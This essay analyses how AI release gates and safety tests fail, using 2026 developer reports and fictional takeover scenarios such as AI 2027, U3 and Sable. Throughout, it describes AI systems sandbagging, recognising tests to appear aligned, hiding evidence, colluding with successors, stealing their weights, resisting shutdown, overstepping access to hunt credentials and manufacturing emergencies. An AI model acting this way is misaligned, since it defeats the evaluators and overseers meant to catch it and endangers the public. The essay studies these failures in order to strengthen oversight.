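# Suspended safety tests and release gates in AI takeover scenarios

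## What a release gate is and how one can fail to apply

A release gate is a rule that no one may deploy an AI system until it has passed a stated test or review. Other industries have had such rules for decades. Cars go through crash tests before they reach showrooms, and medical devices go through clinical trials before they reach patients. Gates for frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, are recent, and most are promises that companies make about their own conduct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and that a few legal regimes have begun to turn parts of this practice into law.

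Release gates matter in stories of AI takeover, in which AI systems take power from people and keep it, because the writer has to explain how a dangerous system got past the people whose job was to test it. The explanation is often a crisis. An arms race (as in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025), a war or a disaster leaves no time for review, so someone in authority sets aside the usual checks and the system is released. This explanation rests on three assumptions, any of which could be false: that checks existed, that they would have caught the system, and that the crisis removed them.

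### The basic terms

A safety evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or is disposed to do, in order to judge its risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of disposition in which the company gave its models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none.

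In an external review, people outside the company examine the system or the company's evidence about it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such a review is not in itself a release gate. METR could publish its findings, but no release depended on them, and any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information.

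A misaligned system pursues goals its developers did not intend, such as a coding agent that sabotages its company's research while appearing to help with it. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Misalignment is only one way this can happen. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes adversarial cases, in which a system works against human control, from accidental ones, such as many systems interacting faster than people can supervise them. METR's reviewers thought that agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. Such a deployment would fall well short of loss of control as defined here.

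A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A developer might argue that a coding model is safe enough for employees to use on an isolated network because every attempt it made to get past the monitoring there failed. That argument would cover only that network. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also requires the conclusion to be about the outcome ("the system is safe enough"), not the procedure ("we tested it with the best techniques"). If a gate requires only that a test took place, any system can pass it by being tested, whatever the results.

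### From training to public release

OpenAI's Astra went from training to public release in the summer of 2026, and the company's publications from that period show where a release gate can be placed.

The earliest place for a gate is training. Developers first adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on enormous amounts of data. They then refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. After agents in one of its hacking evaluations broke into another company's systems, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it hardened its research environments. It paused one large run for longer and restarted it on August 28 under new safety and security requirements. Having to meet those requirements before restarting is closer to a gate on training than the two-week pause, which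 was a choice.

The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a system inside the company that built it. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in Astra and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Internal use can be riskier than it sounds. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that companies often use "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may be able to change the company's code or launch training runs, which a customer's chatbot cannot do. Outsiders also see much less of internal systems, because there are no customers to complain and no journalists trying the product.

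Anthropic has given the fullest account of a gate at this step. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, describes a 24-hour window before employees could use the model widely as an agent. A small group ran about a dozen quick assessments, which included replaying a week of real coding requests under monitoring and having security specialists try to get the model to steal its own weights. Research leadership reviewed a single recommendation before lifting the block. The team found no coherent misaligned goals, and internal use began on February 24.

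Over the following weeks Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In several, the model searched a computer's memory for passwords and other credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from it. When asked to stop one evaluation job, it stopped every similar job on the server, including other people's. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal, so this was not misalignment in the strong sense. But Anthropic had not caught the worst of the behaviour during the 24-hour window.

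After using a model internally, a company can give a few outsiders access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive security work. OpenAI restricted one capability of Astra instead of the whole model. Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of testers got access first for advanced hacking work, and that OpenAI planned to widen this access once it was confident in how the model behaved among them. A gate at this stage might require a set period without serious incidents before more people get access.

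Public release is the final step, and the one most people associate with safety testing. On September 3, OpenAI released Astra, which its *Safety overview* describes as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The gate was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written policy on dangerous capabilities, which requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches the "Critical" level in hacking. OpenAI both wrote that rule and decided that Astra had met it.

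A gate on public release does not touch anything that happens earlier. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, as Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*. Nor did Anthropic put the model on general sale when it announced it, so a rule that applied only to general sale would have had nothing to act on. (Anthropic adds that its own safety policy did not require it to hold the model back. It simply chose to.)

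*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by METR, argues that testing before public release is probably necessary but not sufficient. Testing before sale makes sense for products such as cars and toys, where the main danger is to the buyer. A powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, even before release, if a thief steals the weights, an employee misuses the system, or the system misbehaves during training or internal work. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens must take precautions long before they have anything to release, and METR wants AI developers to do the same.

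Moving the gate earlier can make evidence harder to gather. Mythos Preview's worst behaviour, for example, came to light only through monitored internal use. A rule that forbids internal use until the evidence is complete would block the activity that produces much of it. This seems to be a better reason for a graduated gate, with a few users and close monitoring at first, than for no gate.

Whether a release gate applies can also depend on what "deploy" means. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats deployment as releasing a system, while Bengio and colleagues also count a company's own use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal use, concludes that the word could cover such use in most of the cases it examined. Two companies could therefore both promise not to "deploy" an untested model, with only one of them ruling out internal use.

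### Five ways a gate can fail to stop a system

Suppose a company builds an AI agent called Larch, which runs long computing jobs without supervision. A rule says that no one may deploy such an agent until independent testers have spent 30 days running it on realistic long jobs, and the testers can forbid its use. Larch is misaligned and starts to disable its own monitoring on long jobs, which a proper test would reveal on about day 20. Here are five ways Larch could still end up in use.

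The gate may never have existed. For example, if the rule covers only sale to the public, there is no gate on internal use, and the company can put Larch to work on its own servers the week training ends without breaking any rule.

The gate may be empty, meaning it exists on paper but its test is missing, unrealistic or unable to stop a release. For example, the testers might get their full 30 days but spend them asking Larch short questions, without giving it tools or long jobs, and Larch would pass. The gate would be just as empty if the testers saw the sabotage on day 20 but could only write a memo about it, or if the company could break the rule without consequence.

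A gate can also become empty without anyone changing it. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell tests from real use, so a test that worked on last year's model may not work on this year's. Anthropic found signs in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite that Mythos Preview was privately considering whether it was being tested. Leadership could have held Mythos Preview back after its 24-hour window, but I think the window was still partly empty because the test didn't push the model hard enough in long sessions, where the problems later appeared.

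Erosion is slower. The 30-day test was genuine when the company adopted it. Then a minor update got 20 days because little had changed, and the company cut the next test to 12 to meet a customer's deadline. The version before Larch got five days, with the rest to follow after release, and Larch also gets five. No one ever proposed abandoning the 30-day test, and it is still in the policy.

A waiver is an exception for one system or use that the rule itself allows. Here the rule lets the head of the testing office exempt an agent for a single stated purpose if waiting would do more harm than going ahead. She signs an exemption for Larch to schedule ships at one port. Everyone else who wants to use Larch must still wait 30 days.

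Suspension is an open decision to set the gate aside temporarily because of an emergency. For example, suppose an attack brings down the electricity grid. The government declares an emergency and suspends the 30-day test for 90 days for any system that helps restore power, and Larch is running substations by the weekend.

In all five versions, an untested or badly tested Larch is in use. The versions differ in who had to decide something and in what would have prevented this.

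| Failure | Decision needed | Emergency needed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never existed | None | No | Write the rule, or extend it to the uses it leaves out |
| Empty | None | No | A realistic test, and testers who can block release |
| Eroded | Many small exceptions, none of them a decision to drop the gate | No | A fixed minimum, and a running count of exceptions |
| Waived | A formal exemption under the rule | No, though one may prompt it | Narrow grounds, a named signatory and an end date |
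| Suspended | An open order setting the gate aside | Yes | An expiry date, and a shorter test that still applies |

A remedy can be useless if it addresses the wrong failure. If Larch's testers asked only short questions, a strict expiry date on emergency orders would change nothing, because Larch would pass the test once the order lapsed and testing resumed.

Real cases often mix the categories. A long run of waivers can amount to erosion, and a government can suspend a gate that was already empty. One can sort out a mixed case by asking what would have happened without the emergency. The suspension mattered if a working test would have stopped the system, but if the system would have been released anyway, the emergency was not the reason the gate failed. This is a judgement about something that did not happen, so it will sometimes be uncertain, particularly when nobody knows how good the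 test was.

The historical evidence is also biased toward suspensions. A suspension leaves a dated, signed order, and so does a waiver, at least when the office that grants it publishes it. Erosion leaves scattered small decisions that each looked reasonable, and a gate that never existed leaves no record. Anyone who searches the past for failed gates will therefore find the suspensions first, and may overestimate how often emergencies are to blame.

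The questions for each case are whether a gate covered the use that did the harm, whether its test could have caught the problem, and who set the gate aside and under what power. If an emergency removed the gate, was it later restored? For the takeover scenarios, is there much in place today that an emergency could suspend?

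## How AI 2027 and similar scenarios get a misaligned system past review

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as it automates its own research. Each of its models, from Agent-0 to Agent-5, helps to build the next, and a Chinese rival called DeepCent stays a few months behind. The story splits in October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, which may be misaligned. In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue, and AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, it votes against continuing, and humans stay in charge.

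In AI 2027, Agent-4 gets past review because the evidence against it is inconclusive and a rival is close. The scenario has hardly any safety checks for an arms race to remove, and nobody declares an emergency or suspends a law.

### Reviews before the vote

By the time Agent-4 exists, outsiders have had several chances to look at OpenBrain's models, and none of those chances could have stopped one.

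In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain responds to this danger by keeping the model secret, but continues to use it for AI research inside the company. Withholding Agent-2 is cautious as a decision about public release, but AI 2027 points out that safety researchers had worried most about internal use to speed up AI research.

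The next month, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the US government, including the Department of Defense and the AI Safety Institute, to stay on good terms with the only people who could stop the company. The officials are most interested in how useful Agent-2 would be in cyberwarfare. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as external deployment only, so the British see nothing of Agent-3 while it transforms the company's research.

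In the online edition of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gives Agent-3-mini, a cheaper model, to outside evaluators a week before it goes on sale in July. One evaluator trains it further on public data about biological weapons and finds that it gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions. OpenBrain releases it anyway, arguing that the model resists attempts to talk it out of its restrictions, so only someone who stole the weights could use it this way. That might be right, but nothing in the story suggests that the evaluators could have delayed the release if they disagreed.

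### Agent-4 and the committee

Agent-4 arrives in September. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, and they make roughly a year of algorithmic progress every week. They also handle the company's cybersecurity. Agent-3 tests whether Agent-4 is aligned, but most of its tests are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so Agent-4 recognises them and acts aligned.

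Two results still look bad. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment research, as though Agent-4 had been doing it badly on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover during work unrelated to either.

The worried researchers add a third result to these. They had deliberately built misaligned models to test whether the company's methods would detect or fix the misalignment, and the methods did neither reliably. Their colleagues answer that the probes and the other tests often raise false alarms, and that even if Agent-4 were misaligned, it could surely do little harm on secure computers with Agent-3 watching it.

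In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 until the team can finish more tests. Leadership is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. Then a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House, which also worries that OpenBrain has become too powerful, expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of executives and government officials. The committee has no basis in statute, and it manages the project whose safety it has to judge.

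The researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other staff reply that slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government attacked the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty, both of which they consider extreme and unlikely. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise that adds safety training and better monitoring with almost no loss of speed. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4.

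Because Agent-4 was already running, the researchers needed a majority vote to turn it off, and inconclusive evidence left it on. A release gate on internal use would have kept it off on the same evidence. OpenBrain's committee had the authority to stop the system, but no rule for when it had to do so. The case therefore belongs with those in which a gate never existed, rather than those in which one was suspended.

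If a rule had required them to stop using Agent-4, the six members who voted to continue would have had to set it aside openly, weeks after a leaked memo and with Congress watching. They might have done so even then, but the compromise let them keep Agent-4 without having to say that they were accepting the risk.

In August, officials and the company agree to have an emergency shutdown system for datacenters where anything suspicious turns up. By October something clearly suspicious has turned up, but AI 2027 does not explain why no one uses the system in the race ending.

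### What the committee lets through afterwards

OpenBrain now makes a few quick fixes. It edits the Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and retrains Agent-4 a little with a new technique. The warning signs go away, but Agent-4 is as misaligned as before and has become more careful. When a company trains a model until the warning signs stop, their absence is only weak evidence that the model is safe. AI 2027 raises the same problem earlier with Agent-3, which fabricates data less often as its honesty training continues. The falling rate could mean that Agent-3 has become more honest or that it has become better at lying.

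Agent-4's main job is to design its successor, and it designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November "after some debate on alignment and control issues". AI 2027 describes no other review of Agent-5, the most dangerous system in the story, before this deployment. The company keeps older models on as monitors, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are far too weak for the job, and Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5. The committee then grants Agent-5 more autonomy, partly on evidence that Agent-5 arranged for it to see.

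By this point DeepCent has slipped to three months behind. China's leader, frightened by his own researchers' case that the AIs may be misaligned, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them.

In October, the committee hears that a pause is too dangerous because China is close behind. Later, a pause is considered unnecessary because China has fallen back, which undercuts the October argument. If a narrow lead and a widening lead both count as reasons to continue, the size of the lead isn't determining the decision. The other objection in October is that a treaty seems unlikely, but a month later China is asking for one.

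AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. Everything in the scenario that resembles emergency politics happens after that.

In AI 2027, Agent-5 passes only one formal review. OpenBrain releases it to the public in 2028 after a safety case shows that it would always refuse malicious requests from bad actors. A footnote reads, "This one is actually true!" The safety case is sound, but it covers misuse by customers, and the danger comes from Agent-5's own goals. A review can therefore reach a correct conclusion and still let a misaligned system through if it covers the wrong hazard.

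Agent-5 then persuades the US military that China is using its AI to build terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. Despite their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop, commanders speed up Agent-5's deployment in the armed forces. To build weapons and robots faster, both countries set up special economic zones in which an AI plans production and "red tape is waived". AI 2027 does not specify which rules are waived, though the zones are for factories and laboratories. Waiving AI testing would have made little difference by then, because Agent-5 already had complete control of OpenBrain's computers.

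### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the same committee sees the same evidence but votes 6–4 to slow down. Two members changing their votes would be enough to produce this different outcome. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the change to public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment.

OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first, but locks the shared memory that half a million copies had been using to communicate. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much alignment expertise. The team isolates frozen copies of Agent-4 from earlier weeks and asks each the same questions about its research. The copies can no longer coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another. Using a new lie detector, the team works out that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries in order to align its successor to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4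 down.

The evidence in October was inconclusive partly because no one had slowed down to collect more. Restricting Agent-4 and watching it closely produced the proof that the committee's sceptics had asked for, which is another reason for a graduated gate.

Caution costs OpenBrain its lead. Its replacement model, Safer-1, speeds up AI research 20-fold, where Agent-4 managed 70-fold. To make up the difference, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets him direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This is the closest that either ending comes to emergency law. It suspends no test, and its effect is to let OpenBrain stay ahead with a slower and safer model. (It works only because the companies' leaders agree not to fight it in court.)

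The gates don't work particularly well after that, either. In April 2028 OpenBrain builds Safer-4, which is vastly more intelligent than any human. AIs have written most of its tests and most of its safety case. Some of the researchers beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind, so OpenBrain goes ahead. Safer-4 is aligned because of months of earlier work on transparent models, but if that work had contained a mistake, the review would probably have missed it. DeepCent, under the same pressure, settles for an alignment method that seems fine to everyone in the room, and gets a misaligned system.

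The habits that lead to disaster in one ending are still present in the other. The AI Futures Project prefers the vote to slow down, but says that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation and that it does not endorse many of the choices in either branch.

### U3, and a race between several companies

Clymer (2025), in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, tells a related story about a model called U3. (Clymer is an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research and formerly worked at METR, according to Faggella's *Where Human Civilization Might Crumble First*.) U3 grows more capable by training on its own improvements, and it automates research inside the company that built it. People worry about its alignment and about how hard its thoughts are to read, but their concerns go largely unheeded amid intense commercial and geopolitical competition. As in *AI 2027*, the important step is using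 the model inside the company, which the company allows because of the race.

In Clymer's story, U3 covertly gains control of its developers' infrastructure, sabotages their safety measures and spreads to rival countries. It then uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, so that humans will be less able to resist, and follows the war with engineered diseases. The war can't explain why anyone skipped a review, because it starts after U3 has already got past the people who might have stopped it.

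AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revisits the world of *AI 2027* with two main assumptions changed. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind, and Agent-4 now resists being shut down. The US government is also somewhat more competent. As a result, the new scenario has more gates than *AI 2027*, and they fail in different ways.

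The first decision, in the spring of 2027, is commercial. Some executives want more time to fix their models before selling them, but they lose the argument to others who say that whoever reaches the market first will get the revenue and investment. NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, then updates the software behind a hospital network's medication dispensers and removes a rarely used safety check to speed up the software. Four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph finds from the logs that Neuro-2 had identified the risk of an overdose but had not reported it.

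After the disaster, NeuroMorph withdraws the model, and Congress passes a law requiring the companies to give the Department of Energy their most advanced models' weights for national security evaluations. Mostly the same people still make the decisions inside NeuroMorph. The company raises safety's share of its computing power from 4% to 9% and retrains the model. With OpenBrain's lead growing, it starts using the result, Neuro-3, internally, even though it can't rule out that the misalignment has only become subtler.

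When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the President orders a test in which Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, have a week to examine each other under the Department of Energy's supervision. Agent-4 has already removed the most damning evidence from its logs, and it casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the results look ambiguous to the human scientists. Officials know that shutting Agent-4 down might let China win the race. The White House still decides it can't let an AI run if it is "more likely than not to be misaligned", and orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy.

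The President's order nearly reverses the committee's vote. The evidence is again uncertain and the rival again close, but this time the uncertainty is treated as a reason for caution. The order comes too late, because weeks earlier Agent-4 had used its position in OpenBrain's cybersecurity to let Chinese hackers steal its weights. From China it sends copies to cloud providers and cryptocurrency-mining sites, and in November it publishes its weights for any government that wants to run them. No gate covered these copies, and the President's order could be enforced only on OpenBrain's computers.

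### The recurring devices

The three scenarios reuse a few plot devices to get a dangerous system past the people who might stop it. Most of these devices match one of the five ways a gate can fail, though some depend on details the stories leave open.

| Device | Examples | How the gate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | DeepCent two months behind; American companies one month apart | A motive, which could lead to any of the five |
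| Ambiguous evidence | Agent-4's noise and probe results | Empty if the test can't settle the question; never existed if use continues by default |
| Cosmetic repair | The edited Spec and brief retraining of Agent-4 | Empty |
| Internal use that no gate covers | Agent-2 to Agent-5; Neuro-3 | Never existed |
| Manufactured foreign threat | Agent-5's weapons scare | Closest to suspension, but with no order |
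| Waived red tape | Special economic zones in both endings of *AI 2027* | Waived if existing law permits exemptions, otherwise suspended |

Rivalry appears in all of these scenarios, but it explains less than it seems to about how misaligned systems get past review. The White House in the 2026 scenario faces about as much rivalry as the Oversight Committee does, and it still stops Agent-4. A race gives people a reason to continue, but whether they can depends on what the rules require, and in *AI 2027* the rules require almost nothing before internal use.

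The weapons scare is the best candidate for a suspension, because people accept a risk in response to a supposed danger from abroad, but the story mentions no rule or test that the commanders set aside. They give up only their reluctance to take humans out of the loop. The fictional AIs Sable and Skynet gain power through an emergency more directly. The formal rules involved in the economic zones are about building things.

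Erosion plays a smaller part and mostly affects human control in general. OpenBrain's staff are sceptical at first about deferring to Agent-3 on strategy, but become less so as its short-term advice proves useful. Agent-5 likewise gains autonomy gradually by being valuable to the administration, without any single decision to hand over the government.

### Forecast or plot?

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* as a forecast. It says its goal was "predictive accuracy" and that the scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (war games played through discussion) and feedback from more than 100 people. The writers worked one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and several times discarded the draft and started over. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first, following the course of events they found most plausible, and added the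 slowdown ending afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

Kokotajlo and colleagues call their forecasting task impossible, present AI 2027 as one of many possible futures, and compare predicting Agent-4's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The scenario may be too optimistic about the reviewers, since Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that no one would catch an Agent-4 at all.

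A takeover scenario needs its gate to fail, because there is no takeover if testers catch the system and it stays off. Every such scenario will therefore contain a failed gate, whether real gates would fail nine times in ten or once in a thousand. These fictional failures are not evidence of how often real gates would fail, however many scenarios one reads. In the 2026 scenario, for example, the government runs a review and acts on it, so the plot gives Agent-4 another way out by having thieves take its weights just beforehand.

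The way *AI 2027* was written partly answers this. If its authors really did work forwards, the race vote reflects what they thought likely at that point, and they chose the slowdown vote for its outcome. But then the evidence for the race vote is the authors' own judgement. The story presents that judgement vividly, but it gives readers who doubt that a committee would vote that way no further reason to believe it.

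The tabletop exercises could provide more independent evidence, since the players make their own choices. The useful figure would be how often players stopped a suspect system, which the number of exercises doesn't show. Even that figure would need careful interpretation, because people who join a game about AI takeover already have a fair idea of what will happen. The 2026 scenario doesn't count as a second opinion, because it shares AI 2027's timeline, several of its characters and some of its team.

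The details of how Agent-4 gets past review are better evidence than the outcome, because the plot required only the outcome. AI 2027 could have used a war, a declared emergency or a repealed law. It used a close vote under a government contract, hasty retraining, and a definition of "deployment" that left out a company's own use. These choices are some indication of what well-informed forecasters found easiest to believe in 2025. They are also easier to check than a prediction about 2027, because whether any law would stop a company from using an Agent-4 internally depends on existing statutes.

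## Releasing a stronger AI to stop an AI-caused emergency

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 comes into use without a declared emergency. In two other well-known stories, people give an AI more power because of an emergency that the AI itself caused.

### Skynet and Sable

In the film *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), Air Force general Robert Brewster supervises the development of Skynet, an AI for the US military. A computer virus is invading servers around the world, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, presses Brewster to activate Skynet to stop it. Brewster does, without realising that the virus is Skynet, which has already become self-aware. Skynet launches nuclear missiles that same day. The heroes hope to destroy its central computer but find that it has none, because it is software that has spread across connected machines.

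Before then, only Brewster's own caution seems to keep Skynet from being released. The emergency triggers the release, but there may never have been a release gate to suspend.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells the story of an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic runs Sable, its new model, overnight on 200,000 GPUs (the chips that run AI models) to attempt hard mathematics problems. Within about an hour, Sable's thinking has changed so much that Galvanic's monitors can't reliably recognise thoughts about escape. Sable also works out how to think so that its next round of training will reinforce the habits it wants to keep. Galvanic is pleased with the results, trains on them, and releases Sable to corporate customers days later. Sable steals a copy of its own weights, then breaks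 into Galvanic and replaces the weights of a second model, Sable-mini, with ones it has designed. Galvanic then releases Sable-mini to the public.

All this happens before any emergency. About five months later, Sable is worried about rival AIs, especially in military laboratories it can't reach. It uses a specialised version of itself to design a virus, which escapes from an institute in San Francisco. The infection feels like a mild cold, but about a month later it causes 12 types of cancer. Existing drugs are scarce and treat only eight of them. People devote every GPU in the world to Sable-mini, which can propose a cure for one patient after studying their genome for an hour. Six months after the outbreak, 10% of humanity has died, and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. The cancers later return.

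The plague makes people depend on Sable-mini and give it far more computing power. This would also leave no chips for training the rivals that worried Sable. Sable-mini is already public by then, so the plague doesn't get Sable past a release gate. That gate had failed months earlier because it had no real check in it. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage from the book explaining that Galvanic had validated its safeguards on previous models, and that an alarm that should have gone off did not.

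AI in Context makes videos for 80,000 Hours, the careers charity behind *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, and its 40-minute retelling of the story changes several of these steps. In the video, Sable reasons in words and adjusts its own weights directly, while in the book it reasons in numbers and subtly shapes Galvanic's training. The makers wanted to show that the danger doesn't require a breakthrough in how AI works. They also simplified or cut the several waves of the pandemic and the other versions of Sable. The book's version is more useful here because people already use and trust Sable-mini when the emergency begins.

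### Is a test worth the delay?

Given what people in the story know, there is a good argument for handing the chips to Sable-mini. Patients are dying every day, and no team of doctors could design a separate cure for each of them. More patients would die during a month of testing, and anyone who wants that delay has to justify it to their families by explaining what the tests were likely to find.

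The argument has defenders outside fiction. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that delaying new technology greatly harms people, as ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin’s techno-optimism* reports. A threat may also grow while testers work. A draft announcement of Anthropic's Mythos Preview leaked shortly before the official one. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the draft's warning about coming models that find and use software flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". A weaker system might be useless against an attacker with such a model, however well tested it was.

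So testing has a price, and the question is when the price is too high. A test is worth its delay if

p × s × L > d × T

Here p is the chance that the system is dangerous, s is the chance that the test detects the danger, and L is the loss if a dangerous system goes into use. The loss from each day of delay is d, and T is the test's length in days. The left side is the loss that the test prevents on average, and the right side is the loss from waiting for it.

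Suppose a system has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one would kill 10,000 people. A ten-day test with a 50% chance of detecting the danger would save 0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 100 lives on average. If d people die for each day of delay, the test would lead to 10 × d deaths, so it would save more lives than it loses if d is below 10. The table shows variations of this example.

| Situation | Lives saved by testing (p × s × L) | Lives lost by waiting (d × T) | Does the test pay? |
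|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times: delay costs 2 lives a day | 100 | 20 | Yes |
| Emergency: delay costs 50 lives a day | 100 | 500 | No |
| Same emergency, but a one-day test with a 30% chance of detection | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| Same emergency and ten-day test, but the system gets enough authority to kill 100,000 people | 1,000 | 500 | Yes |

An emergency raises d, the daily harm from delay, so a long test may no longer be worthwhile. A short test may still be, even if it is much less reliable. An emergency can also raise L, the possible loss, because people give the system more authority so that it can help. For example, Sable-mini gets every GPU, and Skynet ends up with nuclear missiles. If d and L both rise tenfold, the case for testing is as strong as before.

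In the extreme case of the Sable story, a plague kills 10% of people in six months, or about 4.4 million a day on average if the world has 8 billion people. Suppose that Sable-mini could prevent all these deaths from the day it was released, an assumption that favors release. Delaying release by ten days for a test would then lead to 44 million deaths. But a dangerous Sable-mini would eventually kill everyone. With the same 2% and 50% as before, the test would save 80 million lives on average, so it would be worth waiting even during the plague.

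That result depends on the test having a real chance of working. In the story it has almost none, because Sable designed Sable-mini's weights, altered the logs to hide this, and thinks in a way that Galvanic's monitors can't read. When s is close to zero, even a short delay is a waste, and people need a better test.

The formula leaves out false alarms. If the test wrongly fails 5% of safe systems, and each of those systems would have saved 1,000 lives, false alarms lead to an average of 0.98 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 49 deaths. In the original example, testing would then save lives on balance only if delay led to fewer than about 5 deaths a day. The formula also assumes that someone acts on a bad result. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain released Agent-3-mini despite what the evaluators found.

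A larger problem arises when the system caused the emergency, because the harm from delaying its release is then easy to overestimate. In *Terminator 3*, the virus does more damage every hour, which the Chairman reasonably counts as harm from waiting, but activating Skynet won't remove the virus, so waiting does no extra harm. The correct value of d is the harm that releasing the system would prevent, which is hard to know in advance and may be much less than the harm the emergency is doing.

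A system that controls the emergency can also control how severe it becomes. If officials have a rule to drop testing once delay causes more than a fixed number of deaths, a misaligned system only has to push the death toll above that number.

When the cause of an emergency is unknown, people should also be more suspicious of the AI system proposed to end it. Suppose officials in the example think there is a 10% chance that the system caused the crisis, and a 2% chance that it is dangerous if it didn't. Then p rises from 0.02 to about 0.12, and the ten-day test saves about 590 lives on average, so it is worth doing even if 50 people die for each day of delay. The idea that an AI system caused the crisis is less far-fetched since AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, though 10% may seem high.

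### Project Glasswing

The formula compares only full release now with full release after a test. In April 2026, Anthropic chose an option between these for Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic said in its April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected that other developers would soon build similar models and that some would not be careful. It therefore gave the model to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Its 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Simon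 Willison, an independent software developer, approved of restricting access in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

Testing had gone well beyond the 24-hour review before internal use. Anthropic gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to examine its hacking skills and the risks of weapons, manipulation and loss of control. In one outside test, it became the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. It found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment).

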